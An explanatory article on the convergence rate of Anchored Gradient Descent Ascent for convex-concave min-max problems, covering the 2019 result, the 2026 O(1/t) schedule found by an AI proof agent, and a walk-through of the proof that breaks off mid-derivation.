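# AlphaProof Nexus and the convergence rate of Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent

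## Min-max problems and the question left open in 2019

Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent (Anchored GDA) is an algorithm for min-max problems, in which one side picks x to make a quantity small while the other picks y to make it large. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, April 2026) proves that the algorithm can approach a solution at a rate of O(1/t), where t is the number of steps. Earlier work had come close to that rate without reaching it. An AI agent at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

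Surina and colleagues left the details of the agent for a later paper, which appeared on 21 May 2026. In that paper, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) introduced the system as AlphaProof Nexus. They announced the optimization result again, along with solutions to nine of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and proofs of 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Most of the attention went to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's article, *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, mentioned the optimization result in half a sentence, describing it as an improvement to a known bound in convex optimization.

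Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote both papers, described the problem as a seven-year-old question in min-max optimization. It dates from 2019, when Ryu, Yuan and Yin proposed Anchored GDA in *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring* and proved the slower convergence guarantee that the agent improved.

### Min-max problems and saddle points

A min-max problem involves a function L(x, y), where x and y can each be a number or a list of numbers. One side chooses x to make L small, and the other chooses y to make L large.

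In a penalty kick, for example, suppose the kicker shoots left with probability x, the goalkeeper dives left with probability y, and the keeper saves the ball exactly when both choose the same side. The chance of a save is then L(x, y) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). If the kicker favours the left, the keeper does better to dive left more often, which makes the right more attractive to the kicker, and so on. These adjustments stop only at x = y = 1/2, where the chance of a save is one half and neither player can change it alone.

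The best-known min-max problem in machine learning is training a generative adversarial network (GAN). One neural network generates images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training adjusts the weights x of the first network to lower a score L and the weights y of the second to raise it. Ryu and colleagues designed their algorithm with GANs in mind.

A solution of a min-max problem is a saddle point: a pair z* = (x*, y*) at which neither side gains by moving alone. In symbols,

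L(x*, y) ≤ L(x*, y*) ≤ L(x, y*) for all x and y.

The theory discussed here assumes that L is convex in x and concave in y. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, as with a bowl or a flat ramp. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down. Ryu and colleagues noted that the cost function of a practical GAN does not satisfy this assumption, so a theorem for convex-concave problems is at best a guide to what happens in GAN training.

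Write z = (x, y) for the two sides' choices together. The gradient operator is

G(z) = (∇x L, −∇y L),

where ∇x L is the direction in which L rises fastest as x changes, and ∇y L is the same for y. Because of the minus sign, −G(z) points each side towards its own improvement: down in x, up in y. For a convex-concave L, G is zero exactly at the saddle points, and solving the min-max problem amounts to finding a zero of G.

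Nearly everything that follows rests on two properties of G. The first is that G is monotone:

⟨G(z) − G(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two arrows point broadly the same way and zero when they stand at right angles. Going from w to z, then, the change in G never points against the direction of travel. With a single variable and nothing to maximize, this would just mean that the slope of L never decreases, and in general it follows from L being convex in x and concave in y. The second property is that G has a Lipschitz constant K, a number with

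‖G(z) − G(w)‖ ≤ K‖z − w‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. A large K means that the gradient can change abruptly over a short distance.

### Measuring progress

An algorithm for such a problem produces a sequence of points z(0), z(1), z(2) and so on, and we need a measure of how far z(t) is from solving the problem. The traditional measure is the duality gap, which adds up how much each side could gain by switching to its best reply. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, observed that this gap can be hard to measure in practice. It can also be infinite when x and y may take any value. If L = xy and x is not zero, the maximizing side can gain without limit by making y huge, so the gap is infinite at points arbitrarily close to the solution. The squared gradient norm ‖G(z(t))‖² avoids both problems. The algorithm already computes G at every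 step, and the norm is zero exactly at a solution.

This error shrinks at rate O(1/t) if there is a constant C such that ‖G(z(t))‖² ≤ C/t for every t, where C may depend on the problem and the starting point but not on t. Taking ten times as many steps then makes the bound ten times smaller.

This guarantee is a last-iterate rate, meaning it applies to the final point z(t). Much of the older theory instead gives guarantees for the average of all the points so far. That average can be close to a solution even when the points circle the solution forever and never get near it. Ryu and colleagues pointed out that people who train GANs keep the last weights, or an average that favours recent ones, so a theorem about the plain average does not explain what they observe.

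### Why the plain method fails

The obvious algorithm is gradient descent ascent (GDA). At each step x moves a little downhill and y a little uphill:

z(t+1) = z(t) − α(t)G(z(t)),

where α(t) > 0 is the step size. For ordinary minimization the corresponding method works well. For min-max problems it fails on about the simplest example there is, L(x, y) = xy with single numbers x and y. The penalty kick is this same example in disguise: measured from the solution, with u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, the chance of a save is 1/2 + 2uv. (The only difference is that probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.)

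For L = xy the gradient operator is G(x, y) = (y, −x), and the only saddle point is (0, 0). One step with step size α takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). The new squared distance to the solution is

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²),

since the cross terms −2αxy and +2αxy cancel. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². With α = 0.1 that is a growth of one percent per step, and after 1,000 steps the squared distance is about 21,000 times what it was at the start. Here ‖G(z)‖² equals x² + y², so the error measure grows by the same factor. Smaller steps slow the growth, but 1 + α² exceeds 1 for every nonzero α, and no sequence of step sizes brings the point any closer to the solution.

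For L = xy, G(z) is at a right angle to the line from the solution to z. The ideal path is a circle around the solution, but each step follows the tangent and so lands outside the circle. Ryu and colleagues showed the same behaviour with a differential equation, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the distance to the solution stays constant. If a term such as 0.2x² is added to xy, the continuous path spirals inwards. They also proved that plain GDA converges whenever L is strictly convex in x, even with noisy gradients, provided the steps shrink suitably. Plain GDA can therefore fail on problems that are monotone but lack this curvature, such as L = xy, where the inner product in the definition of monotone is zero for every pair of points.

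### Anchoring

Researchers have found several ways to counter the outward drift. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and uses that gradient for the real step. On L = xy, this gradient tilts slightly inwards, enough to overcome the drift. Optimistic GDA gets a similar effect by adding a correction based on the change between the last two gradients.

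Anchoring uses neither a trial step nor a past gradient. Its origin is a 1967 paper by Halpern on fixed points, that is, points with z = T(z) for a given map T. Halpern considered nonexpansive maps, which never increase the distance between two points. Applying such a map over and over need not lead anywhere: a quarter-turn about the origin is nonexpansive, and repeating it sends a point round the same four corners forever. Halpern's remedy was to mix in some of the starting point each time,

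z(t+1) = β(t) z(0) + (1 − β(t)) T(z(t)),

with a weight β(t) that decreases to zero. Ryu and colleagues also credited the James–Stein estimator, a method in statistics that improves several estimates at once by shrinking them all towards a chosen point.

Halpern's scheme does not carry over to GDA directly, because a GDA step is not nonexpansive. On L = xy it stretches every distance by the factor √(1 + α²). As Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, explain, the textbook way round this is to replace the step by the resolvent of G, a map that is always nonexpansive for monotone G. But each application of the resolvent means solving an equation, which usually costs far more than evaluating G once. Ryu and colleagues instead attached the anchor to the cheap step. Their algorithm, Anchored GDA, is

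z(t+1) = z(t) − α(t)G(z(t)) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)).

The last term pulls the iterate back towards the starting point z(0), called the anchor, with weight β(t). The formulas for α(t) and β(t) together form the schedule.

It may seem odd that a pull towards the start, which is presumably a bad point, should help. Sohrabi and colleagues give the clearest explanation. The anchored step is exactly an ordinary GDA step on a modified problem, with the operator

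G(z) + (β(t)/α(t))(z − z(0)).

Anchoring adds a shallow bowl in x and a shallow dome in y to L, both centred on the starting point. This gives the problem the curvature that L = xy lacks, but it also shifts the solution towards z(0), so the ratio β(t)/α(t) has to fall to zero during the run. Sohrabi and colleagues compare anchoring to weight decay, which penalizes large weights in a neural network, except that the anchoring penalty is centred on the initial weights and eventually vanishes.

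The schedule is therefore a compromise. If the ratio shrinks slowly, the algorithm stays near the solution of the wrong problem for a long time. If the anchor is weak and the steps are large, the iterates can drift outward as they do in plain GDA. The schedules in the 2019 theorem and its 2026 successor balance these two effects differently.

### One gradient per step

Anchored GDA is a single-call method, meaning it evaluates the gradient once per step, while extragradient evaluates it twice. This saves at most a factor of two in computation, but the difference matters more when gradients are noisy. Machine learning software usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, so each evaluation has some error. Surina and colleagues note that under such noise, extragradient and optimistic methods often need computationally demanding double sampling to keep their estimates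 unbiased, or they accumulate noise.

Optimistic GDA needs only one new gradient per step, so it can also count as single-call, but it relies on the difference between two successive gradients. When the steps are small, the true difference is small, but the noise in the two estimates does not cancel. Ryu and colleagues tested the method on L = xy with random noise. It failed to converge in two natural settings and worked only when the weight on the correction shrank to zero more slowly than the step size. They proved that the last iterate of a slightly modified Anchored GDA does converge under noise. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for convex-concave problems, but it does not include a convergence rate.

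Later evidence gives modest support to the same conclusion. Sohrabi and colleagues tested their own method, a close relative of Anchored GDA that applies the anchor before evaluating the gradient, on a problem with only two variables, L = xy with added noise. After 1,000 gradient evaluations, its error was nearly ten times smaller than any rival's, and two extragradient-type methods had barely moved from their starting values. In the GAN experiments of 2019, anchoring helped on a dataset of handwritten digits but not on one of small colour photographs.

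Noise is therefore a reason to care about Anchored GDA, but the question that the AI agent settled concerns exact gradients. Faster algorithms exist for that setting. For example, Yoon and Ryu reached O(1/t²) by combining anchoring with extragradient steps.

### The 2019 theorem

Ryu and colleagues proved their rate for the schedule

α(t) = (1 − p)/(t + 1)^p and β(t) = (1 − p)γ/(t + 1),

where γ ≥ 2 sets the strength of the anchor and p is a number strictly between 1/2 and 1. If L is convex-concave, has a saddle point and has a gradient with a finite Lipschitz constant, then

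‖G(z(t))‖² = O(1/t^(2−2p)).

The closer p is to 1/2, the larger the exponent 2 − 2p and the better the guarantee. At p = 1/2 the exponent would equal 1, but the theorem excludes that value. The following figures illustrate the exponent's effect for a target error of 10⁻⁶, with all constants set to 1.

| p | Rate | Steps to reach 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/t^0.2 | 10³⁰ |
| 0.75 | 1/t^0.5 | 10¹² |
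| 0.6 | 1/t^0.8 | about 3 × 10⁷ |
| 0.51 | 1/t^0.98 | about 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| 1/2 (excluded) | 1/t | 10⁶ |

The excluded value would save a factor of about thirty over p = 0.6 but, at least in theory, very little over p = 0.51.

The formulas look arbitrary until one sees where they come from. Ryu and colleagues began with continuous time, which we can call s to keep it apart from the step count t, and studied the differential equation

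dz/ds = −G(z) + (γ/s)(z(0) − z).

A point that obeys this equation follows −G while feeling a pull towards the anchor that fades like 1/s. Monotonicity implies that the velocity of the point and the rate of change of G along its path never point against each other. From this Ryu and colleagues derived a bound on the speed:

s²‖dz/ds‖² ≤ γ‖z − z(0)‖².

The speed falls at least as fast as the distance from the anchor divided by s. But by the equation itself, G(z) is the anchor's pull minus the velocity, and for a path that stays in a bounded region both of these shrink like 1/s. So G shrinks like 1/s as well. The exact result is

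‖G(z(s))‖² ≤ 4γ²‖z(0) − z*‖²/s².

In continuous time, then, the squared gradient norm falls like 1/s², much faster than the theorem's rate for the actual algorithm. A computer has to follow the curve in straight steps, and Ryu and colleagues gave step t the length (1 − p)/(t + 1)^p. The lengths of the first t steps add up to roughly t^(1−p), so this is how much continuous time they cover. Substituting s = t^(1−p) into 1/s² gives 1/t^(2−2p), the rate in the theorem. With the same substitution, multiplying the pull γ/s by the step length gives (1 − p)γ/(t + 1), the anchor weight in the schedule.

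In this view, p controls how fast the algorithm moves along the continuous path. With p = 0 the steps would have constant length, and the rate would be 1/t² if straight steps followed the curve exactly. They don't. In the earlier example L = xy, each step of size α multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². Under the 2019 schedule, α(t)² is proportional to 1/t^(2p), and the sum of these terms over all steps is finite if p > 1/2 and infinite otherwise.

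### Where the argument stops

An early lemma in the proof uses the condition p > 1/2 to show that the points z(t) stay within a bounded distance of the solution. At each step, the anchor shrinks the squared distance by a fraction of order 1/t, while the error from taking a straight step can enlarge it by a fraction of order K²/t^(2p). If 2p > 1, the enlargement eventually becomes negligible compared with the shrinkage, whatever the constants are. At p = 1/2, both are of order 1/t, so neither dominates and the lemma no longer applies. Ryu and colleagues noted this dependence in the lemma's statement. A later part of the proof, which controls how much the steps change from one to the next, needs the same condition.

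For p below 1/2 the obstacle lies in the algorithm itself. Ryu and colleagues reported that simple tests on problems like L = xy diverge there, and wrote of the limit on the rate: "This is not an artifact of the proof." A short calculation shows why. Take L = Kxy, whose Lipschitz constant is K, and apply the same anchored step to two different points. The squared distance between them is multiplied by

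(1 − β)² + K²α².

This is less than 1 only if K²α² is smaller than 2β − β². When p is below 1/2, α² shrinks more slowly than β, so eventually every step moves the two points further apart, whereas when p is above 1/2, every step eventually brings them closer together.

At p = 1/2, the 2019 formulas give K²α² = K²/(4(t + 1)) and 2β = γ/(t + 1), so the outcome depends on the constants. The points separate at every step if K² is larger than 4γ and eventually come together if it is smaller. A better proof therefore could not make the old schedule safe at p = 1/2 on steep enough problems. This calculation does not rule out another schedule with the same powers of t and better constants.

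The same calculation shows that, despite the figures in the table, choosing p just above 1/2 can greatly prolong the phase in which the steps push points apart. With K = 10 and γ = 2, this phase lasts until about step 100,000 at p = 0.6 and until about step 3 × 10¹⁰ at p = 0.55. A user who knows K can avoid this by dividing the step size by K, but the 2019 proof would still require p to be strictly greater than 1/2.

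### Who asked the question

Ryu and colleagues may not have regarded the missing endpoint as an open problem. They described their rate as slightly slower than O(1/t) and explained why nothing better than O(1/t) was to be expected, so the natural question is whether the algorithm reaches O(1/t) itself. But for future work, their conclusion instead suggests studying other notions of convergence and versions of the algorithm that can handle constraints on x and y. When Yoon and Ryu reviewed earlier work two years later, they reported the rate with its condition p > 1/2 and moved on to their faster method.

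In April 2026, Surina and colleagues explicitly asked whether Anchored GDA can achieve O(1/t) under the standard assumptions or whether its rate is fundamentally slower, such as (log t)^c/t for some constant c > 0. A slower rate was a reasonable worry, since logarithms often appear at the point where a sum such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … stops being finite. With constants again set to 1, reaching an error of 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.7 × 10⁷ steps at a rate of (log t)/t, compared with 10⁶ at a rate of 1/t.

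Two outside researchers, Cai and Zheng (2026), soon described the gap in similar terms. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, a Yale University note dated 15 April, they wrote that the 2019 result "leaves open" whether the faster rate is possible. (They state the rate as O(1/√T) for the gradient norm, which becomes O(1/T) after squaring.) Their note builds on the DeepMind preprint, so it is not quite independent evidence that anyone was asking the question before then. Kohli's seven years are therefore the age of the gap, while the wording of the question dates from 2026. There is also little sign that specialists had tried the case p = 1/2 and failed. For anchoring without a look-ahead step, Cai and Zheng cite only two earlier analyses, the 2019 one and the AI agent's.

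## The new schedule and the guarantee it gives

The theorem that Surina and colleagues published makes three assumptions:

- L is differentiable, convex in x and concave in y.
- The gradient operator G has a finite Lipschitz constant K.
- L has at least one saddle point z*.

Pick any number γ ≥ 2 and any starting point z(0), and run Anchored GDA with the schedule

α(t) = 1/(K√(t + γ)) and β(t) = γ/(t + γ).

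Then there is a constant C such that

‖G(z(t))‖² ≤ C/t for every t ≥ 1.

The 2019 theorem makes the same three assumptions, so the better rate does not come from narrowing the class of problems. The second and third assumptions each exclude some simple functions. L(x, y) = x⁴ − y⁴ has a saddle point at the origin, but its gradient steepens without limit as x or y grows, so no finite K exists. L(x, y) = x meets the second assumption because its gradient is constant, but it has no saddle point, because the minimizing side can always lower L by decreasing x. G equals (1, 0) everywhere for this function, so no algorithm can make it smaller. The assumptions do not require L to curve, and they allow it to have many saddle points.

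The theorem also assumes that x and y can be any numbers, but the probabilities in the penalty kick must lie between 0 and 1. Cai and Zheng extended the result to problems with such limits. They kept the same schedule and added a projection, which moves the point to the nearest permitted one after each step. Their error measure, which equals ‖G(z)‖ when there are no constraints, shrinks at the same rate.

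The constant C depends on K, on γ and on the distance from the starting point to a solution. It does not depend on the number of variables. Cai and Zheng give an explicit version. They bound the norm of the gradient, and squaring their bound gives

‖G(z(t))‖² ≤ 625(√12 + 1)² γ²K²‖z(0) − z*‖² / (t − 1 + γ).

The factor 625(√12 + 1)² is about 12,500. The formula holds for every solution z*, so if there are several, the one nearest the starting point gives the best bound.

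### What "exact" means

Tsoukalas and colleagues call the result an "exact O(1/t) convergence rate". Here "exact" means that the new bound has the full exponent, unlike the 2019 bound, and no logarithmic factor.

Equivalently, the product t‖G(z(t))‖² stays below a fixed number at every step. With the 2019 rate at p = 0.6, the product could grow like t^0.2. With a rate of (log t)/t, it could grow like log t, which has no upper limit but only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, from 6.9 to 13.8. Growth that slow is hard to detect, so running the algorithm on a few test problems could not have settled whether the product stays bounded.

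The "exact" O(1/t) rate is an upper bound, so it allows the error to shrink faster than 1/t. The paper doesn't prove a matching lower bound, which would require a problem on which the error stays above some fixed multiple of 1/t. For this particular schedule, L = xy is such a problem, as the next calculation shows.

The bound on the squared gradient norm also limits how much the two sides could gain. Cai and Zheng note that a bound on the gradient implies a bound on the duality gap. If x and y may together move a distance of at most R, the two sides' possible gains add up to at most R‖G(z(t))‖, because L is convex in x and concave in y. This is at most R√(C/t), so halving the bound on the gains takes four times as many steps.

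### The method on L = xy

Plain GDA fails on L = xy with any step sizes, so this problem is a natural first test for the new schedule. The figures below were calculated directly from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

Here K = 1. With γ = 2 and the starting point (1, 0), the schedule is α(t) = 1/√(t + 2) and β(t) = 2/(t + 2), and each step computes

x(t+1) = (1 − β(t))x(t) − α(t)y(t) + β(t),

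y(t+1) = (1 − β(t))y(t) + α(t)x(t).

The lone β(t) in the first line is the pull towards the anchor, whose x-coordinate is 1. The squared gradient norm is again x² + y².

| Step | Point under Anchored GDA | Its squared gradient norm | Plain GDA with the same step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.707) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.592, 0.813) | 1.01 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.389, 0.702) | 0.64 | 2.5 |
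| 4 | (0.319, 0.596) | 0.46 | 3 |

The two methods take the same first step because the anchor exerts no pull on a point that still sits on it. That step increases the error, which the theorem allows because it limits the error at each step but doesn't guarantee that the error always falls. From the second step onwards, the anchor's pull more than offsets the outward drift.

For plain GDA, the last column has an exact formula. Each step multiplies the squared norm by 1 + α(t)² = (t + 3)/(t + 2). Nearly everything cancels in the product of these fractions, leaving (T + 2)/2 after T steps. After 1,000 steps, plain GDA has reached 501, while Anchored GDA is at about 0.004.

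For the anchored run, t‖G(z(t))‖² is about 3.0 after 10 steps and 3.9 after 100. After 1,000 steps it is within one percent of 4, and 4 is its limit. This number comes from the modified problem that the anchor creates. With r = β(t)/α(t), its operator G(z) + r(z − z(0)) is zero, for L = xy and the anchor (1, 0), when

y = r(1 − x) and x = ry.

The solution of these two equations has squared norm r²/(1 + r²). In this run r² = 4/(t + 2), so the squared norm is 4/(t + 6), and t times the squared norm tends to 4. The iterates lag behind this solution as it moves, but the lag shrinks like 1/t, while the distance from the moving solution to the true one shrinks only like 1/√t. In the long run, nearly all of the error is therefore bias from the anchor.

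For L = Kxy, any γ ≥ 2 and any starting point, the same calculation gives the limit γ²K²‖z(0) − z*‖², which is zero only if the run starts at the solution. This schedule therefore cannot guarantee a rate faster than 1/t across all convex-concave problems. The calculation does not rule out a faster rate for another schedule.

Anchored GDA with the new schedule is also slow on easy problems. For example, L = (x² − y²)/2 curves upward in x and downward in y, and its G(z) is z. Plain GDA with a constant step size of 1/2 halves the distance to the solution at every step. The anchored method again has an error close to 4‖z(0)‖²/t, because the fading pull towards the starting point slows it down. A user who knows that a problem has this much curvature has no reason to use the anchor.

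### The size of the constant

In the example L = xy, a constant of 4 would be enough, since t‖G(z(t))‖² stays below 4. The constant in Surina and colleagues' theorem comes to about 35,000, and the formula from Cai and Zheng gives about 50,000.

With C = 35,000, the guarantee is very loose. The squared norm starts at 1, and the bound drops below 1 only after 35,000 steps. The theorem guarantees an error of 10⁻⁶ only after 35 billion steps, whereas the actual run reaches it in about four million.

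The limit in the example is proportional to γ², K² and the squared distance to the solution, as is the bound from Cai and Zheng, so the bound needs those factors. A larger γ therefore increases the eventual error, which on L = xy is 25 times larger with γ = 10 than with γ = 2, the smallest value that the theorem allows. The factor of about 12,500 in front of the bound is loose.

The constant might be much larger for some other problem than for L = xy, so this one example does not show how loose that factor is in general. But nobody seems to have tried hard to make it small. For problems without constraints, applying the intermediate estimates in the note by Cai and Zheng directly to the last step already gives about 13,500 instead of 50,000 when γ = 2. With K = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the best possible constant for γ = 2 therefore lies between 4 and 13,500.

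Optimistic GDA, a related method, has a bound with a much smaller constant. Ryu and colleagues proved in 2019 that the bound is 289K²‖z(0) − z*‖²/t. This is a weaker kind of guarantee, however, because it applies to the best point found so far and not to the last one.

This makes the theorem of little use for predicting how many steps a particular run will take, but it doesn't affect the rate, which describes how the error scales as t grows.

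### Old and new formulas side by side

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the schedule as a "novel parameter choice". Substituting p = 1/2, the value that the earlier theorem excludes, into the 2019 formulas shows that the new schedule is closely related to the old one.

| | 2019 schedule at p = 1/2 | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α(t) | 1/(2√(t + 1)) | 1/(K√(t + γ)) |
| Anchor weight β(t) | γ/(2(t + 1)) | γ/(t + γ) |
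| Ratio β(t)/α(t) | γ/√(t + 1) | Kγ/√(t + γ) |

In both columns, the step size falls like 1/√t and the anchor weight like 1/t. The schedules differ in the factor K, the number added to t, and the size of the anchor weight, which for the same γ is eventually twice as large in the new schedule.

The factor K matters most. Suppose we multiply L by 4, so that L = 4xy and K = 4, and start again at (1, 0) with γ = 2. Under the 2019 formulas at p = 1/2, the squared distances to the solution over the first four steps are

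1, 5, 9.2, 13.7, 20.4,

and they keep growing. The new schedule responds to the steeper gradient by making the step size four times smaller. The product α(t)G(z(t)) is then what it was for L = xy, and the algorithm visits exactly the points in the earlier table. The same holds for any problem: multiplying L by a constant changes G and K by the same factor and leaves the path alone.

This also removes the long early phase in which the 2019 schedule can push points apart. On L = Kxy, K cancels from the factor by which each step multiplies the squared distance between two points. The factor becomes

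1 − (2γ − 1)/(t + γ) + γ²/(t + γ)²,

which is less than 1 at every step for every γ ≥ 2.

The other two changes matter less. Adding γ instead of 1 to t ensures that the anchor weight never exceeds 1, so the pull can bring a point back to the anchor but never beyond it. Under the old formulas, with γ = 10 and p = 1/2, the weight on the second step is 2.5, enough to move the point well past the anchor. After many steps, the choice between γ and 1 makes hardly any difference.

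The new schedule doubles the anchor weight, but when K = 1 it also doubles the step size, so the ratio of the two is nearly unchanged. Both schedules therefore follow almost the same sequence of modified problems, and the new one takes steps about twice as long. The 2019 formulas with p = 1/2 and γ = 2 also work on L = xy. They are slower at first, with a squared norm of 0.82 after four steps instead of 0.46, but t‖G(z(t))‖² again tends to 4. On this family of examples, the new schedule's main advantage is that it works for every K, while the old one at p = 1/2 works only if K is small enough.

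In return, the user has to know K. The 2019 formulas do not contain K, and for p above 1/2 the 2019 theorem guarantees eventual convergence however large K is. Under the new schedule, an overestimate is safe because any number larger than a Lipschitz constant is also a Lipschitz constant, though the guaranteed error grows with the square of the value used. An underestimate can make the method fail. On L = xy with γ = 2, if the value used for K is less than half the true one, every step pushes points apart and the anchor is too weak to counteract this.

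## Why the proof works

Surina and colleagues' proof needs nothing more advanced than inner products, the triangle inequality and induction. It is easiest to follow from the end. Solving the update rule for the gradient gives

α(t)G(z(t)) = z(t) − z(t+1) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)),

and the triangle inequality then gives

‖G(z(t))‖ ≤ ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖/α(t) + (β(t)/α(t))‖z(t) − z(0)‖.

So the gradient is small if the points stay within a fixed distance of the start and the steps between them shrink fast enough. If the steps have length of order 1/t, like the anchor weight β(t), the bound on the gradient is of order 1/(tα(t)), and a larger step size α(t) makes it smaller. Most of the proof shows that both conditions still hold when α(t) is as large as 1/√t. Then ‖G(z(t))‖ is of order 1/√t, and its square is of order 1/t.

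### The points stay near the solution

Write u = z(t) − z* for the current distance from a solution, as an arrow, and v = z(0) − z* for the initial one. Subtracting z* from both sides of the update gives

z(t+1) − z* = w − αG(z(t)), where w = (1 − β)u + βv,

with α and β short for α(t) and β(t). Squaring the length of both sides gives

‖z(t+1) − z*‖² = ‖w‖² − 2α⟨w, G(z(t))⟩ + α²‖G(z(t))‖².

Since β is never more than 1, w is a weighted average of u and v, and ‖w‖² is at most (1 − β)‖u‖² + β‖v‖².

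The inner product splits into a part with u and a part with v. Since G is zero at z*, applying monotonicity to z(t) and z* gives ⟨u, G(z(t))⟩ ≥ 0, so the part with u cannot move the point farther from z*. The part with v can have either sign, but expanding ‖2βv + αG(z(t))‖² ≥ 0 shows that it adds at most 2β²‖v‖² + 0.5α²‖G(z(t))‖².

The Lipschitz constant, applied to the same pair of points, gives ‖G(z(t))‖ ≤ K‖u‖. Adding everything up,

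‖z(t+1) − z*‖² ≤ (1 − β + 1.5α²K²)‖z(t) − z*‖² + (β + 2β²)‖z(0) − z*‖².

The −β comes from the anchor and shrinks the old distance, while the 1.5α²K² comes from the straight step and enlarges it. The last term appears because the anchor pulls towards z(0) rather than z*.

Surina and colleagues then prove by induction that

‖z(t) − z*‖² ≤ 12‖z(0) − z*‖² for every t.

If this holds at step t, the inequality above carries it to step t + 1 provided that −11β + 18α²K² + 2β² ≤ 0. Under the new schedule, α²K² = 1/(t + γ) and β = γ/(t + γ), so after multiplying by (t + γ)² the requirement becomes

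(18 − 11γ)t + γ(18 − 9γ) ≤ 0.

Both terms are zero or negative when γ ≥ 2. With γ = 2 and t = 0, the left side is zero, so 12 is the smallest number for which this induction works at γ = 2. The bound is still loose. In the run on L = xy in the previous section, the squared distance never exceeded 1.5 times its starting value.

By the triangle inequality, the points also stay within a distance D of the anchor, where D = (√12 + 1)‖z(0) − z*‖, or about 4.5 times the initial distance to the solution.

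### The steps shrink like 1/t

Write d(t) = z(t+1) − z(t) for the step from one point to the next. To compare d(t+1) with d(t), Surina and colleagues take the update at step t + 1, write G(z(t+1)) as G(z(t)) plus a change, and use the update at step t to eliminate G(z(t)). The result is an exact identity:

d(t+1) = A d(t) − α(t+1)[G(z(t+1)) − G(z(t))] + ε(t)(z(0) − z(t)),

where

A = α(t+1)/α(t) − β(t+1) and ε(t) = β(t+1) − (α(t+1)/α(t))β(t).

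The last term would vanish if the ratio β/α stayed constant. It appears because the schedule keeps changing the problem the algorithm is solving, and it is small, of order 1/t², because the change is slow.

The first two terms carry over the previous step. Their squared length is

A²‖d(t)‖² − 2Aα(t+1)⟨G(z(t+1)) − G(z(t)), d(t)⟩ + α(t+1)²‖G(z(t+1)) − G(z(t))‖².

Here monotonicity and the Lipschitz constant enter a second time, now applied to two consecutive points. By monotonicity the inner product is not negative, so the middle term can only help, as long as A is not negative either. Surina and colleagues take A ≥ 0 for granted, and Cai and Zheng supply the reason: α(t+1)/α(t) is the square root of (t + γ)/(t + 1 + γ), which is at least (t + γ)/(t + 1 + γ) and so at least β(t+1). By the Lipschitz bound, the last term is at most α(t+1)²K²‖d(t)‖². Therefore

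‖d(t+1)‖ ≤ q(t)‖d(t)‖ + |ε(t)|D, with q(t) = √(A² + α(t+1)²K²).

The proof now needs two estimates, for every t ≥ 1:

q(t) ≤ 1 − 1.15/(t + 1 + γ) and |ε(t)| ≤ γ/(t + γ)².

With these, another induction shows that ‖d(t)‖ ≤ E/(t + γ) for a constant E. The 1.15 matters because it is larger than 1. The target bound shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/(t + 1 + γ) at each step. If the actual steps shrink slightly faster than that, the surplus of 0.15 can offset the small push from the changing schedule.

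If the constant were exactly 1, there would be no surplus, and the product (t + γ)‖d(t)‖ could grow by about γD/t at every step. These increments add up to a multiple of log t, so the argument would give a bound of order (log t)²/t on the squared gradient norm, the kind of rate that Surina and colleagues wanted to rule out. With a constant c between 1/2 and 1, the argument would give only a bound of order 1/t^(2c−1).

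The proof uses no other facts about L. It uses convexity and concavity only to show that G is monotone, so the theorem holds for any monotone, Lipschitz G that has a zero, even if G doesn't come from a min-max problem. The saddle point is used only as the fixed reference point in the bound on the distances.

### The estimate that the preprint leaves to Lean

Surina and colleagues don't fully prove the two estimates in their written version. In an appendix, they expand both quantities for large t and find that q(t) is approximately 1 − γ/(t + γ) and ε(t) is approximately −γ/(2(t + γ)²). Since γ is at least 2, which is larger than 1.15, the estimates hold once t is large enough. The expansion doesn't show that they hold for small t, such as 1 or 10, so the paper refers the reader to the Lean proof for those cases.

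The missing cases affect the constant in the theorem but not the rate. The threshold for t depends only on γ. Before t reaches it, the bound on the distances also limits the length of the steps, so a large enough E covers them.

Cai and Zheng closed the gap by hand less than two weeks after the preprint's posting, with 9/8 in place of 1.15. Their argument is short. Put s = t + 1 + γ. Since √(1 − x) ≤ 1 − x/2,

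A = √(1 − 1/s) − γ/s ≤ 1 − (γ + 1/2)/s,

and therefore

q(t)² ≤ (1 − (γ + 1/2)/s)² + 1/s.

They compare the right-hand side with (1 − 9/(8s))². The difference between the two, multiplied by s², is

(9/4 − 2γ)s + (γ + 1/2)² − 81/64.

This expression has to be zero or negative. Its coefficient of s is negative, so it is largest at the smallest possible s, γ + 1, where it equals (−64γ² + 80γ + 79)/64. This value is −17/64 at γ = 2 and decreases as γ grows.

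The same lines work with 1.15 instead of 9/8, so the constant in the preprint has an equally short proof. Direct calculation with γ = 2 shows that both constants are below the largest valid one. That is 1.21 at t = 0, 1.52 at t = 1 and 1.67 at t = 2, and it approaches 2 as t grows.

### From the steps to the gradient

It remains to put the two bounds into the inequality for ‖G(z(t))‖. With 1/α(t) = K√(t + γ) and β(t)/α(t) = Kγ/√(t + γ), this gives

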